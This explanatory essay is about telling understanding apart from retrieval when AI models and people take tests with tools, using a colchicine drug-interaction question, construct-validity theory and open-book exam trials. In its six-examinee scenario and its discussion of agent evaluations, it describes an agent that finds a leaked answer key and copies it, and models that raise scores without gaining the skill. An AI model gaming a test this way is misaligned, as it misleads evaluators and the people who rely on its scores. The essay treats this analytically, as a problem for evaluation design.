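# Evaluating understanding rather than retrieval when people and AI models both have tools

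## Why a correct answer proves less when tools are allowed

Universities, licensing boards and companies that build or buy AI systems test people and AI models to find out what they understand. Any test covers only a small sample of questions, and people use the score to guess how the examinee would do on others. In a traditional exam, without books or a phone, a correct answer usually comes from understanding or rote memory, with some luck. Answers can now also come from search engines, chatbots and essay-writing services, and the text an AI model learned from may have included the test.

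### One question, six routes

Suppose a pharmacology exam, or a test of a medical AI model, includes this question. A patient with kidney disease takes colchicine for gout and now has a chest infection. Can the doctor safely add clarithromycin, a common antibiotic?

The answer is no. In the *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Colcrys, a brand of colchicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists taking colchicine with clarithromycin as contraindicated for anyone with kidney or liver impairment. Such patients have died of colchicine poisoning at ordinary doses. The reason takes a little working out, because the body clears colchicine partly through the kidneys and partly with an enzyme, CYP3A4, which clarithromycin strongly inhibits. According to the label, a week of clarithromycin raised total exposure to a dose of colchicine by 282% on average, to nearly four times the usual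 level. Someone with failing kidneys already clears the drug slowly, and clarithromycin also blocks much of the enzyme's activity. The label text dates from 2015, and American Health Packaging's *Colchicine tablets, for oral use* (2026), a label for a generic version, still ties the dose to kidney function and to the patient's other drugs.

Now imagine six examinees who all answer "no".

A doctor who works out the answer from memory, by the steps above, gives a closed-book answer, meaning one made without access to outside material. A colleague who has forgotten the details gives an open-book answer by finding the warning in a reference work and checking that it fits this patient. AI models are likewise called closed-book when they have no search or other tools, and open-book when they do.

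Contract cheating is having someone else do assessed work and submitting it as one's own, for example by buying an answer from a website. According to *Contracting to cheat in higher education*, guidance for British universities, the sellers commonly pass orders on to individual writers, so the student may have no direct contact with the person who worked out the answer. Contract cheating doesn't have to involve payment. *What is contract cheating?*, from Australia's higher-education regulator, TEQSA, includes work by relatives and acquaintances, and the University of Bristol's *Contract cheating* page generally counts a chatbot as a third party too, except in assignments that call for AI.

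The next case is an AI model with no tools that recites the answer because the exam was in its training data. Evaluators of AI often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring. NIST, the US standards institute, describes AI evaluations as a combination of such tasks, designed to correspond to real-world problems, with automatic grading. Once somebody posts the questions and answers online, they can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model, which is called training contamination. The problem is that the model has already been trained on this question with its answer. Training on the FDA label would not count as contamination, since a model has to learn pharmacology from something, as doctors do.

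The remaining two examinees are agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over several steps, for example to search, read files or run code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for outside testers of AI, adds that an agent runs in a loop and decides for itself how to do the task. One agent searches for the exam question, finds a page where somebody has posted the exam with its answer key, and copies the answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, named this problem search-time contamination, which occurs when an agent finds material derived from the test while taking it. The other agent searches for the two drugs, finds the FDA label, establishes that the warning covers kidney impairment, checks the patient's details and concludes that the answer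 is no.

A grader that compares each answer with the key gives all six full marks. The agents leave a trace, the recorded sequence of their messages, tool calls and results during a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls this a "transcript" or "trajectory". The traces would show that one agent opened an answer key and the other a drug label. The model that recited its training data opened nothing, so its record contains no source that would reveal the recitation. The student hands in a single word, which doesn't show how they reached it.

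### What each route predicts about the next patient

Anyone who relies on these examinees cares mostly about patients who were not in the exam. Two small changes to the question are enough to distinguish the possible routes to a correct answer.

In one changed case, the patient takes the same two drugs but has healthy kidneys and liver, so the absolute ban no longer applies. Under the label, if no alternative drug is available, someone who takes 0.6 mg of colchicine twice a day to prevent gout flares should reduce the dose to 0.3 mg once a day. In the other case, the patient still has kidney disease, and the doctor wants to add ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, instead of clarithromycin. The answer is still no, because ketoconazole strongly inhibits the same enzyme.

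| How the examinee reached "no" | Same drugs, healthy kidneys and liver | Kidney disease, ketoconazole instead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, from memory | Probably right that the dose must fall, perhaps unsure by how much | Right, if the doctor remembers what ketoconazole does to the enzyme |
| Doctor, with a reference work | Right, including the dose, while the reference is to hand | Right, on the same condition |
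| Student, with a bought answer | No basis for a prediction without the seller | No basis for a prediction without the seller |
| Model, reciting training data | Likely to repeat "no", which is now wrong | Likely to repeat "no", which happens to be right |
| Agent, copying an answer key | Right only if the key includes this case | Right only if the key includes this case |
| Agent, reasoning from sources | Right, while the search works and the sources are sound | Right, on the same condition |

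Any of these expectations could fail on a given day. The ketoconazole case is poor at exposing recitation because a stock "no" happens to be correct there. The case of the patient with healthy kidneys is much more informative. Azithromycin, a close chemical relative of clarithromycin, is a harder case still. It raised colchicine exposure by only 57% on average, and the label does not list it among the drugs that call for a lower dose. An examinee who relies on the chemical similarity will extend the ban to azithromycin. A better answer is that the ban does not name azithromycin, but the prescriber still has to consider the smaller rise in exposure for a patient who clears colchicine slowly.

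People and AI models can reach a correct answer by the same routes. A medical student who has memorised "never give colchicine with clarithromycin" is reciting, just like the contaminated model, and will refuse the combination to the patient with healthy kidneys for the same bad reason. The agent that worked from the label is more like the doctor who opened the reference work than like the agent that copied the answer key. Real examinees also mix routes. The exam question may have been in a model's training data, and the model may also have learned enough pharmacology to answer it anyway. Its contaminated score would then be accurate, but nobody could tell that from the score alone.

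Theorists disagree about what understanding is, but a modest definition is enough for much of an evaluator's work. An examinee who understands why the two drugs are dangerous together should change the answer when a relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does.

### When looking things up is part of the skill

For a lot of work, a test without tools would measure the wrong thing. A doctor who looks up an unfamiliar pair of drugs is practising good medicine, and looking them up takes some skill. The doctor has to suspect an interaction, choose a trustworthy source, find the right lines in a 26-page document and notice that the ban on combining the drugs depends on how well the patient's kidneys and liver work.

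Even a good source needs careful reading. The Colcrys label lists grapefruit juice in a table of substances that require a lower dose of colchicine. Measurements several pages later show that average exposure to colchicine was only 2% lower after four days of drinking the juice. An examinee who copies from the table will describe the risk of grapefruit juice differently from one who reads both pages.

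Retrieval also shades into reasoning. Suppose the patient's chart has no mention of kidney disease. It records a 78-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, a blood result that many laboratories would report as normal. The label includes a formula for estimating creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × serum creatinine), times 0.85 for women

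For this patient that comes to 62 × 55 ÷ 72 × 0.85, or about 40 mL per minute. The label classifies anything from 30 to 50 as moderate impairment, so the ban on clarithromycin applies to her after all. A search finds both the ban and the formula in seconds, but someone still has to recognize that this patient's chart calls for the formula.

When tools are allowed, an evaluator can mistake one ability for another. The ability or quality a test is supposed to measure, such as clinical reasoning, is called its construct. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so evaluators have to infer it from answers. A confound is something other than the construct that affects the score. Skill at searching should count towards the score if the construct is "finding and applying reliable drug information", but it is a confound if the construct is "recognising a dangerous combination at the bedside, with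 no time to look anything up". In the second case, if two doctors differed only in how well they search, an open-book test would rank the better searcher as the better bedside clinician. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to identify the components of what they are measuring and either measure them separately or keep them from distorting the measurement of the target.

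Some benchmarks test only retrieval. Anthropic describes BrowseComp as a test of whether agents can find hard-to-locate information on the open web, using questions that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. An agent does the task if it finds the answer on an obscure web page, but skips it if it finds a copy of BrowseComp's answer key, even though it found the answer online in both cases.

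In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model gets information that "improperly reveals the solution". The FDA label plainly reveals the solution to the colchicine question, but whether reading it is improper depends on what the test is meant to measure, and the evaluator has to settle that before the test begins. The leaked answer key is easier to rule out, because no clinic needs the skill of copying from it.

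### Two decisions that depend on the score

A hospital is thinking of using an agent to screen prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, with a pharmacist reviewing what the agent flags and what it lets through. The hospital has to decide whether to rely on the agent and whether to rely on the pharmacist.

A closed-book score is of limited use for judging the agent, because the agent will have its tools on the ward. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the surrounding software together, so the hospital should want results from something close to the system it will run. It also needs to know whether the agent scored well by a method that will still work on the ward, where it can look up drug labels but won't find an answer key for its patients. Hamin and Edelman make the same point about agent evaluations in general: if a model can raise its score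 without getting better at the intended skill, the score is less useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

The pharmacist supervises the agent, which means checking its work and accepting, correcting or stopping it. Suppose the agent gets five prescriptions in a hundred wrong. A pharmacist who catches four out of five errors lets one bad prescription through. A pharmacist who checks by asking the same agent the same question may let nearly all five through, and could still earn an excellent mark on a take-home exam with the agent's help. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) start with students who could not explain their own polished coursework, and argue that the same problem arises in job interviews and professional licensing, wherever people accept finished work as proof of understanding. The hospital has this problem with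 its pharmacist, because it needs to know what the pharmacist does when the agent is wrong, and an exam on which the agent gets every answer right doesn't test that.

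## Deciding what a score is supposed to show

The hospital in the previous section wants to say "this agent can assess drug interactions", but a high score alone doesn't establish that. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what else a tester needs. They call it construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the ability or trait the test is meant to measure (the construct).

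### Two ways for a score to mislead

Some tests can be checked against an existing standard. For example, a school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give the same children both and compare the scores. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the harder case, where no available standard fully captures the quality the tester wants to measure.

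Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but anyone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as academic ambition. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should also seem tense to their fraternity brothers, and painful electric shocks should disrupt their thinking more. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to social class and career plans. Cronbach and Meehl supposed that further studies supported the predictions about anxiety and found almost no link to class or career plans, which would make it fairly safe to reject ambition. They called such a web of expected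 relationships a "nomological network" and held that a construct gets its scientific meaning from its place in one.

They also borrowed a point about coaching that applies well to AI models. A test is still a reasonable measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score. Similarly, training a model on pharmacology should help it with new patients, while training it on the exam may only raise its exam score.

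Forty years later Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, divided the threats to construct validity into two kinds. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. A drug-interaction test that covers only two drugs at a time has this fault, because many patients take six or seven. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something outside the construct changes the score. Wordy questions on a science test, for example, can lower poor readers' scores. Irrelevant factors can also raise scores, which Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness". Messick's examples include a reading test whose passage some pupils already know and a sight-reading test that uses a piece the musician has practised. A model trained on the exam questions has the same advantage as that musician.

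Removing one threat can make the other worse. Banning search stops agents from finding leaked answers, but it also stops them from reading drug labels, which is part of the job. Messick admitted that deciding what is irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill at explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power".

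### Following one claim from answer to decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommended writing out the whole argument, from the examinee's performance to the resulting decision, and then checking each step. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains this approach for people who assess health professionals. The argument usually has four steps: from a performance to a score, from the score to ability across the whole range of possible test questions, from that ability to performance in real life, and from there to a decision. According to *The interpretation-use argument*, Kane offered these steps as examples and "not as a checklist", so an evaluator can add or drop some to suit the claim.

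Suppose the hospital gives its agent 200 exam questions about drug interactions, with web search switched on, and it gets 168 right, or 84%.

The hospital first has to assume that each mark records an interaction the agent assessed. If the agent copied an answer key, the grader has recorded the answer accurately, but the agent didn't assess the interaction. The same assumption fails if people cheat or if an agent breaks the test's rules in some other way. These are problems of protocol validity.

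Next comes the step from these 200 questions to all the others the hospital might have asked. Imagine that somebody has posted the answers to 100 of the questions online. The agent gets 98 of those right, and 70 of the other 100. The usual 95% margin of error for a score of 84% on 200 questions is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

or about five percentage points either way. That gives a range of 79% to 89%, and the agent's 70% on the unposted questions lies well outside it. The formula allows for luck in which questions came up, on the assumption that future questions will resemble these. New prescriptions don't have answers posted online, so 70% is the better forecast. It isn't a perfect one, because people may tend to post questions about famous drug pairs, which would have been easier anyway.

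The third step is from exam questions to work on the ward. An exam question names the two drugs that matter and mentions the kidney disease, while a patient's chart might list nine drugs and a blood result that looks normal until someone does the calculation. An agent that searches well using the wording of an exam question has much less useful wording to search with here, and the hospital may also limit the agent to its own drug database.

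Even a good estimate of how the agent will do on the ward doesn't settle how to use it. An agent that is wrong about three prescriptions in ten can't approve them alone, but if nearly all its mistakes are false alarms, it could still be useful to a pharmacist who reviews everything. Cook and Hatala give the similar example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. PSA levels are strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening, partly because it leads to needless biopsies. It remains useful for following patients after treatment. Evidence that supports one use of an exam may also be inadequate for another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an exam that shows whether medical students should pass a paediatrics placement, but would not provide enough evidence to license trainee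 paediatricians to practise independently.

Cook and Hatala advise testers to list their assumptions in advance and focus on the most doubtful ones. In a supervised exam without tools, the most doubtful assumption is often that the results will carry over to real work. When search is allowed, the two earlier steps need at least as much attention.

### A working definition of understanding

So far the claim has been that the agent can "assess" interactions, which might only mean finding the right line in a drug label. If the hospital wants the agent or the pharmacist to understand interactions, it needs to decide what understanding involves. A practical approach is to define understanding by what it enables someone to do. An examinee understands a subject to the extent that they can answer new questions about it, say what changes when a premise changes, find errors in work on it, and judge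 which source bears on a question and why.

For colchicine, a new question could involve an invented antibiotic whose data sheet describes it as a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor. To change the premise, the evaluator could give the patient healthy kidneys and liver, and the examinee should then replace the ban with a lower dose. To test whether the examinee can find errors, the evaluator could supply a colleague's note that approves clarithromycin for the 78-year-old woman because her creatinine is normal. The examinee should notice that her estimated kidney function is only about 40 mL per minute. To test the last ability, the evaluator could ask the examinee to compare the label's entry on grapefruit juice with the measurements later in the same document and explain which is better evidence about the size of the risk.

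This fits Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct comes with statements of the form "people who have this attribute will, in situation X, probably do Y". Each of the four abilities leads to such statements, any of which could turn out false. Examinees who do well on new questions might also turn out to be poor at finding errors. In that case, the hospital should report two scores and give more weight to error-finding when it chooses a pharmacist to supervise the agent.

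The definition leaves open whether an AI model experiences understanding, and a philosopher may well want the word to mean more. The philosopher Ned Block raised one of the best-known challenges to definitions of this kind.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that could hold a typed conversation of a fixed length, say an hour. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of that length. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and returns the next line. The machine's replies are as sensible as its programmers' own, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, since the programmers did all the thinking.

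With a big enough table, the machine would also pass every test in the working definition. It would answer the question about the invented antibiotic and find the mistake in the colleague's note. Anyone who thinks the machine understands nothing has to accept that the definition is wrong about what understanding is.

The definition holds up better as a guide for evaluators, because nobody can build a machine that stores every possible conversation. But a test may cover few enough questions for someone to store all the answers. With 2,000 drugs there are just under two million pairs, and a company could easily store a verdict on each, so something quite close to Block's machine could pass a test that only asks about pairs. There are about 265 trillion ways to choose five drugs, even before accounting for kidney function, age or dose. To rule out stored answers, an evaluator has to draw questions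 from a range too large for anyone to have covered in advance, and keep the chosen questions secret.

### Whether the process matters

Some people think behaviour is sufficient evidence of understanding, while others want to know how the examinee arrived at the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues for looking at the process, because very different processes can produce the same answer. A model may have memorized the text, in which case it usually fails once the wording changes much. Or it may rely on learned associations that survive rewording, such as a link between colchicine, clarithromycin and danger. The paper calls this "comprehension", although it is much less than understanding as defined above. It describes reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. A model that reasons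 about the colchicine patient would check the kidneys and liver, and look for a lower dose only if they were healthy.

Contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of something easier. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to reason through a fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by repeating a familiar procedure. One recommendation is to examine the steps a model writes before its answer, to see whether they are correct and whether the model relied on them.

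A model's written reasoning may be a rationalisation, however. Nwadike and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which models sometimes gave the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. They reply that researchers can measure this problem and train models to reduce it. If the answer reliably changes when researchers alter a step that ought to matter, the model was probably using that step. There is also a theoretical reason to expect written steps to matter. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, does only a limited amount of sequential computation for each word or word fragment it produces. When a problem needs more, the model can write down intermediate results and continue from them. The written steps are therefore useful to the model on hard problems, but a human reader may still misinterpret them.

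Someone who thinks behaviour is enough can answer that a trace is itself behaviour, and that editing it to see what happens is an experiment on behaviour. They can add that a bad process does no harm unless it leads to a bad answer, which the evaluator will find by asking enough questions. But it is hard to know how many questions are enough. The fault might appear only with a rare combination of drugs that no test included, whereas a trace in which the agent never checks kidney function gives some warning in advance. Messick thought that direct study of how people arrive at their answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence of all. The hospital should probably rely mostly on answers to varied new questions, and give more attention to process if the questions may have leaked or if a single failure could kill someone.

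### Choosing whether to test the tools too

A different thought experiment helps clarify who, or what, is taking the test. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga makes the same trip from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled the address. The notebook serves as his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds in it.

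Their argument is about belief, and Otto could believe the address without understanding much about the neighbourhood. Under the working definition, he has to solve a new problem to show understanding. If the police have closed his usual street and he can work out another route, he passes, even though the address came from paper. If he can only follow written directions, he fails, and so would someone who could only follow the same directions from memory.

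Search engines are less like Otto's notebook. Otto automatically trusts what he wrote in it, but an agent that trusted every web page that way would fail the part of the definition about judging sources.

Evaluators can ask which combination of person, model and tools will do the work, and test that combination, even if they haven't settled where Otto's mind ends.

| What the hospital has to decide | What to test |
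|---|---|
| Whether a pharmacist can cope when the network is down | The pharmacist alone |
| Whether a pharmacist can review prescriptions on a normal day | The pharmacist, with the ward's reference works and software |
| Whether a model is a sound basis for several products with different tools | The model alone, and later each product |
| Whether to let this agent screen prescriptions | The model with the tools and settings it will have on the ward |

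The hospital should then limit its conclusion to the combination it tested. If a pharmacist and an agent score 95% together, the pharmacist might have corrected the agent's mistakes or just accepted its answers. The joint score is good evidence about how the pair will do under the same conditions, but poor evidence about the pharmacist, who may one day have to notice that the agent is wrong.

### How AI benchmarks measure up

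In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the designers of language-model benchmarks handle these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these by hand, kept 445, and answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and what its designers claimed.

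About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% relied at least partly on exact matching with an answer key, a method that would give all six colchicine examinees full marks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% gave evidence of construct validity.

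Some of these figures depend on the reviewer. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they want to measure, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative questions and acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse. Designers should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors and explain why the benchmark measures what they say it does.

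Bean and colleagues give two examples of how the permitted tools affect what a question measures. The American mathematics competition AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers manageable by hand. A benchmark that reuses them is a poor guide to how models will handle larger numbers. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems designed to measure reasoning. Its designers treated arithmetic slips as a possible confound and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer to let models answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7, and have the scoring software calculate the result. Otherwise, two laboratories could get different scores because they had provided different tools.

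### Putting a number on construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl hoped that testers would estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct. Suppose creativity is defined as having nothing to do with knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, squaring 0.60 gives a tentative minimum of 36% for creativity's share, which would then lie between 36% and 84%. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity.

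Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to do something similar for AI benchmarks. The starting point was factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. In its simplest form,

scores = loadings × hidden abilities + error

where a loading describes how strongly a test depends on an ability. If several maths tests agree with one another more than they agree with history tests, that is some evidence for a distinct mathematical ability. With language models, though, larger ones tend to do better at almost everything, so the analysis may find little except size. Kearns therefore built size into the calculation as an influence on the hidden abilities. The new method also used an S-shaped curve to link abilities to scores, which start near the level of guessing, climb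 and then flatten out.

The data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as sarcasm, logic and keeping track of shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant ability that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and was related to model size. The three largest abilities in the new method accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The S-shaped curve seems to have made most of the difference, although Kearns credits the inclusion of size with exposing the dominant ability as an illusion. A version with the curve but no size term gave nearly the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

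Kearns also held back each set of questions in turn and used the abilities estimated from the other 18 to predict how the best-performing models would do on it. The average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the main rival method. The new method had a lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single set accounted for about 70% of the gap in the averages.

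Leaked questions are a further problem for this approach. Kearns argues that many benchmarks together can give a sound estimate even if each has faults, which is true when the faults are unrelated and tend to cancel out. But the faults caused by leaks may be related, because training data drawn from a large part of the web could include questions from many of the benchmarks. A model's scores on those benchmarks would then rise together, and factor analysis would count the shared rise as ability.

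## Choosing which tools to allow, and what open-book exams have shown

Before the hospital tests its pharmacists and its screening agent, it has to decide what they may consult. Medical boards faced a similar choice before AI assistants were available, because physicians wanted exams that let them look things up as they do at work. The boards' experiments are a useful guide to the effects of allowing this.

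An obvious measure is the tool gain, the score with a given set of tools minus the score without them, on the same or equally hard questions. But a tool gain doesn't show whether the exam still measures the same ability. If search adds ten points to everyone's score, the ranking stays the same, but if it lifts everyone to 95%, evaluators can hardly use the scores to tell a good pharmacist from a poor one. Evaluators can find out which has happened by looking at item discrimination, or how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker examinees.

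### A randomized trial with 825 physicians

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies specialists and periodically retests them. In *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 825 physicians to four groups, which all took the same modified version of ABIM's retest. Two groups worked closed-book, and two could consult UpToDate, an online medical reference. In each pair, one group had the usual time and the other had 15 minutes more, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). Examiners often give extra time along with a reference, and using four groups let the researchers separate the effect of the reference from that of the extra time.

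Physicians spent an average of 79.2 seconds on each question without UpToDate and 110.3 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Mean discrimination rose from 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.35) to 0.39 (0.37 to 0.41).

These figures come from item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer as a curve that rises with ability. In one common version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

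where *a* is the discrimination. When *a* is zero the curve is flat, and the question can't tell anyone apart. To get a feel for the numbers, take one physician whose ability is a unit above the question's difficulty and another who is a unit below. With *a* at 0.34, their chances are 58% and 42%. With *a* at 0.39, they are 60% and 40%, so the gap widens from 17 points to 19. That is a modest improvement, but many people would have expected the gap to shrink.

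They might have expected this because they thought open-book exams only test look-up skill. If anyone could find the answers, strong and weak physicians would get similar scores and discrimination would fall. The exam could also start to rank people by how well they search. Discrimination alone can't rule this out, since a question that separates good searchers from bad ones also discriminates. But Lipner and colleagues found one strong dimension behind the scores, and concluded that the exam measured the same factor with or without UpToDate. That factor can't be search skill alone, because half the physicians had nothing to search.

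Search skill may still have affected the results if physicians with more medical knowledge also search better. Kuehn (2017), who covered the trial for Medscape, reported that the more skilled physicians gained more from UpToDate. This makes sense, because a physician who already suspects that clarithromycin is dangerous with colchicine knows what to look up, while one who doesn't may not look at all. The evidence supports Lipner's fairly cautious summary, in a press release from ABIM (2017), that the exam "did not become solely a measure of physicians' information retrieval skills".

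The open-book questions discriminated better, but they took 1.4 times as long. In the model above, the precision that a question of suitable difficulty adds to the final score is proportional to the square of *a*, so an open-book question added about as much precision as 1.3 closed-book questions (0.39² ÷ 0.34²). A closed-book exam that used the same time for more questions would have been about as precise. The main reason to allow the reference is therefore that physicians use one at work.

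The physicians were volunteers, and all had either passed the initial certification exam or taken the retest in the previous few years. ABIM employed three of the four authors and was already planning open-book exams, and the publisher of UpToDate was a potential supplier. These interests could not easily have produced the result, because the physicians were randomly assigned and answered identical questions, but an independent replication would be welcome. The trial also tested only one reference work.

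### What happened at Imperial College

Because of the pandemic, second-year medical students at Imperial College London sat an important end-of-year exam at home in 2020, with free use of the internet. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* (Davies, McLean and colleagues, 2021) compared the 337 students who took it with the 320 who had taken a closed-book exam the year before. Each exam had 128 multiple-choice questions. Two of the researchers sorted these into those that only required recall and those that required students to understand or apply something.

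The odds in this table are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

| Type of question | Closed-book, 2019 | Open-book, 2020 | Gain in points | Odds in 2019 | Odds in 2020 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 73.0% | 88.7% | 15.7 | 2.70 | 7.85 | 2.90 |
| Understanding or application | 70.4% | 84.4% | 14.0 | 2.38 | 5.41 | 2.27 |

Davies and colleagues had predicted that the internet would help more with recall. The gains on the two types of question differed by only 1.7 percentage points, but in odds the gain on recall questions was 1.28 times as large. They call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the open book depends on the type of question. The two measures give different results because points get harder to gain as scores approach 100%. Recall scores had less room to rise, yet students eliminated 58% of their errors on recall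 questions, against 47% on the others.

Their statistical model gave 1.28 a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 1.19 to 1.37. But it counted every student's answer as a separate trial, even though the students in each year all answered the same 128 questions. Some questions are much easier than others, and only 16 appeared in both years. If the questions are treated as a sample of those the examiners might have written, the 1.7-point difference has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The larger gain on recall questions could easily be due to which questions were asked each year. The overall gain of about 15 points per question is much more certain, with a margin of about four points.

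Even the overall gain may not be entirely due to the internet. The two groups of students could have differed in ability, although Imperial selected and taught them in much the same way. The exams could have differed in difficulty, although examiners had independently set the same pass mark for both. Nobody supervised the students at home. Davies and colleagues had no evidence of misconduct but couldn't rule it out. They gave each student the questions in a different order to make collusion harder.

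The internet probably helped so much with questions about understanding partly because some of the answers were online. Davies and colleagues also suggest that closed-book students sometimes fail these questions because they have forgotten a fact they need. For example, a student may understand what happens when one drug blocks the enzyme that clears another, but forget that clarithromycin does this. That student would get the question wrong in a closed-book exam, but could look up the missing fact if reference works were allowed.

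How much people gain also seems to depend on what they already know. When Imperial made its final-year exam open-book, the median mark was the same as the year before. *The Effect of Open- vs. Closed-Book Testing on Performance* reports an older experiment with a paediatrics exam, in which medical students scored significantly higher with books but practising paediatricians didn't. Open-book and closed-book scores were highly correlated for the paediatricians but only weakly correlated for the students. An open-book exam may therefore be a good substitute for a closed-book one when testing experienced people, but it could rank beginners quite differently.

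### Time, preparation and learning

References help only if test-takers have time to use them. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* compared scores from 546 physicians who took a subspecialty exam between 2013 and 2016. The average score was 534 with references and 473 without, after adjusting for how well the physicians had done when they first qualified. Physicians with references were also 13.47 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. Some of them might have scored higher with more time, so the gain from references partly depended on how well they paced themselves.

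In *An exploratory study into the effect of time-restricted internet access*, Dijksterhuis, Jozwiak and colleagues (2013) had Dutch trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology answer 150 questions on paper, then gave them 30 minutes online to change any answers. The 153 trainees in the analysis changed an average of 8.4 answers, 6.7 to a correct answer and 1.7 to an incorrect one. Most of the changes were to questions about facts or percentages, or to questions they had at first left as "don't know".

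Scores rose in every training year, but the test didn't become more valid or consistently more reliable. The researchers judged validity by whether trainees with more experience scored higher, which is a rather rough check. Both before and after the internet session, the test could only distinguish the first two years from later ones. The 30-minute session may have been too short to make a difference, as 95% of those who answered a survey question about it said they needed longer. It is also unclear how much of the rise in scores came from the internet, because no group had an extra 30 minutes without it.

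Access to a source may change little if the questions ask for something the source doesn't contain. Walland (2025), in *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments*, looked at 34 exam essays about *Othello* by students of around 16, half of whom had a clean copy of the play. The essays by students with the play had about two more references to the text on average, a difference small enough to be chance. Open-book exams can also be hard. In *Assessment during Covid-19*, 99 first-year medical students in Pakistan averaged 47% on an open-book exam with short written answers.

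People may also study differently if they expect to have a book. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies published up to mid-2013 and found that students may prepare more for closed-book exams. An examiner who announces an open-book exam may therefore test people who know less. AI models don't revise for exams, so this doesn't apply to them. Scores also tended to be higher in closed-book exams, especially when students had prepared more for them. The opposite happened at Imperial, where students had six weeks' notice of the change. Only five of the 37 studies looked at logistics and psychometrics, which includes how well an exam measures what it is meant to measure. Durning and colleagues saw no good case for using either format alone and suggested combining them.

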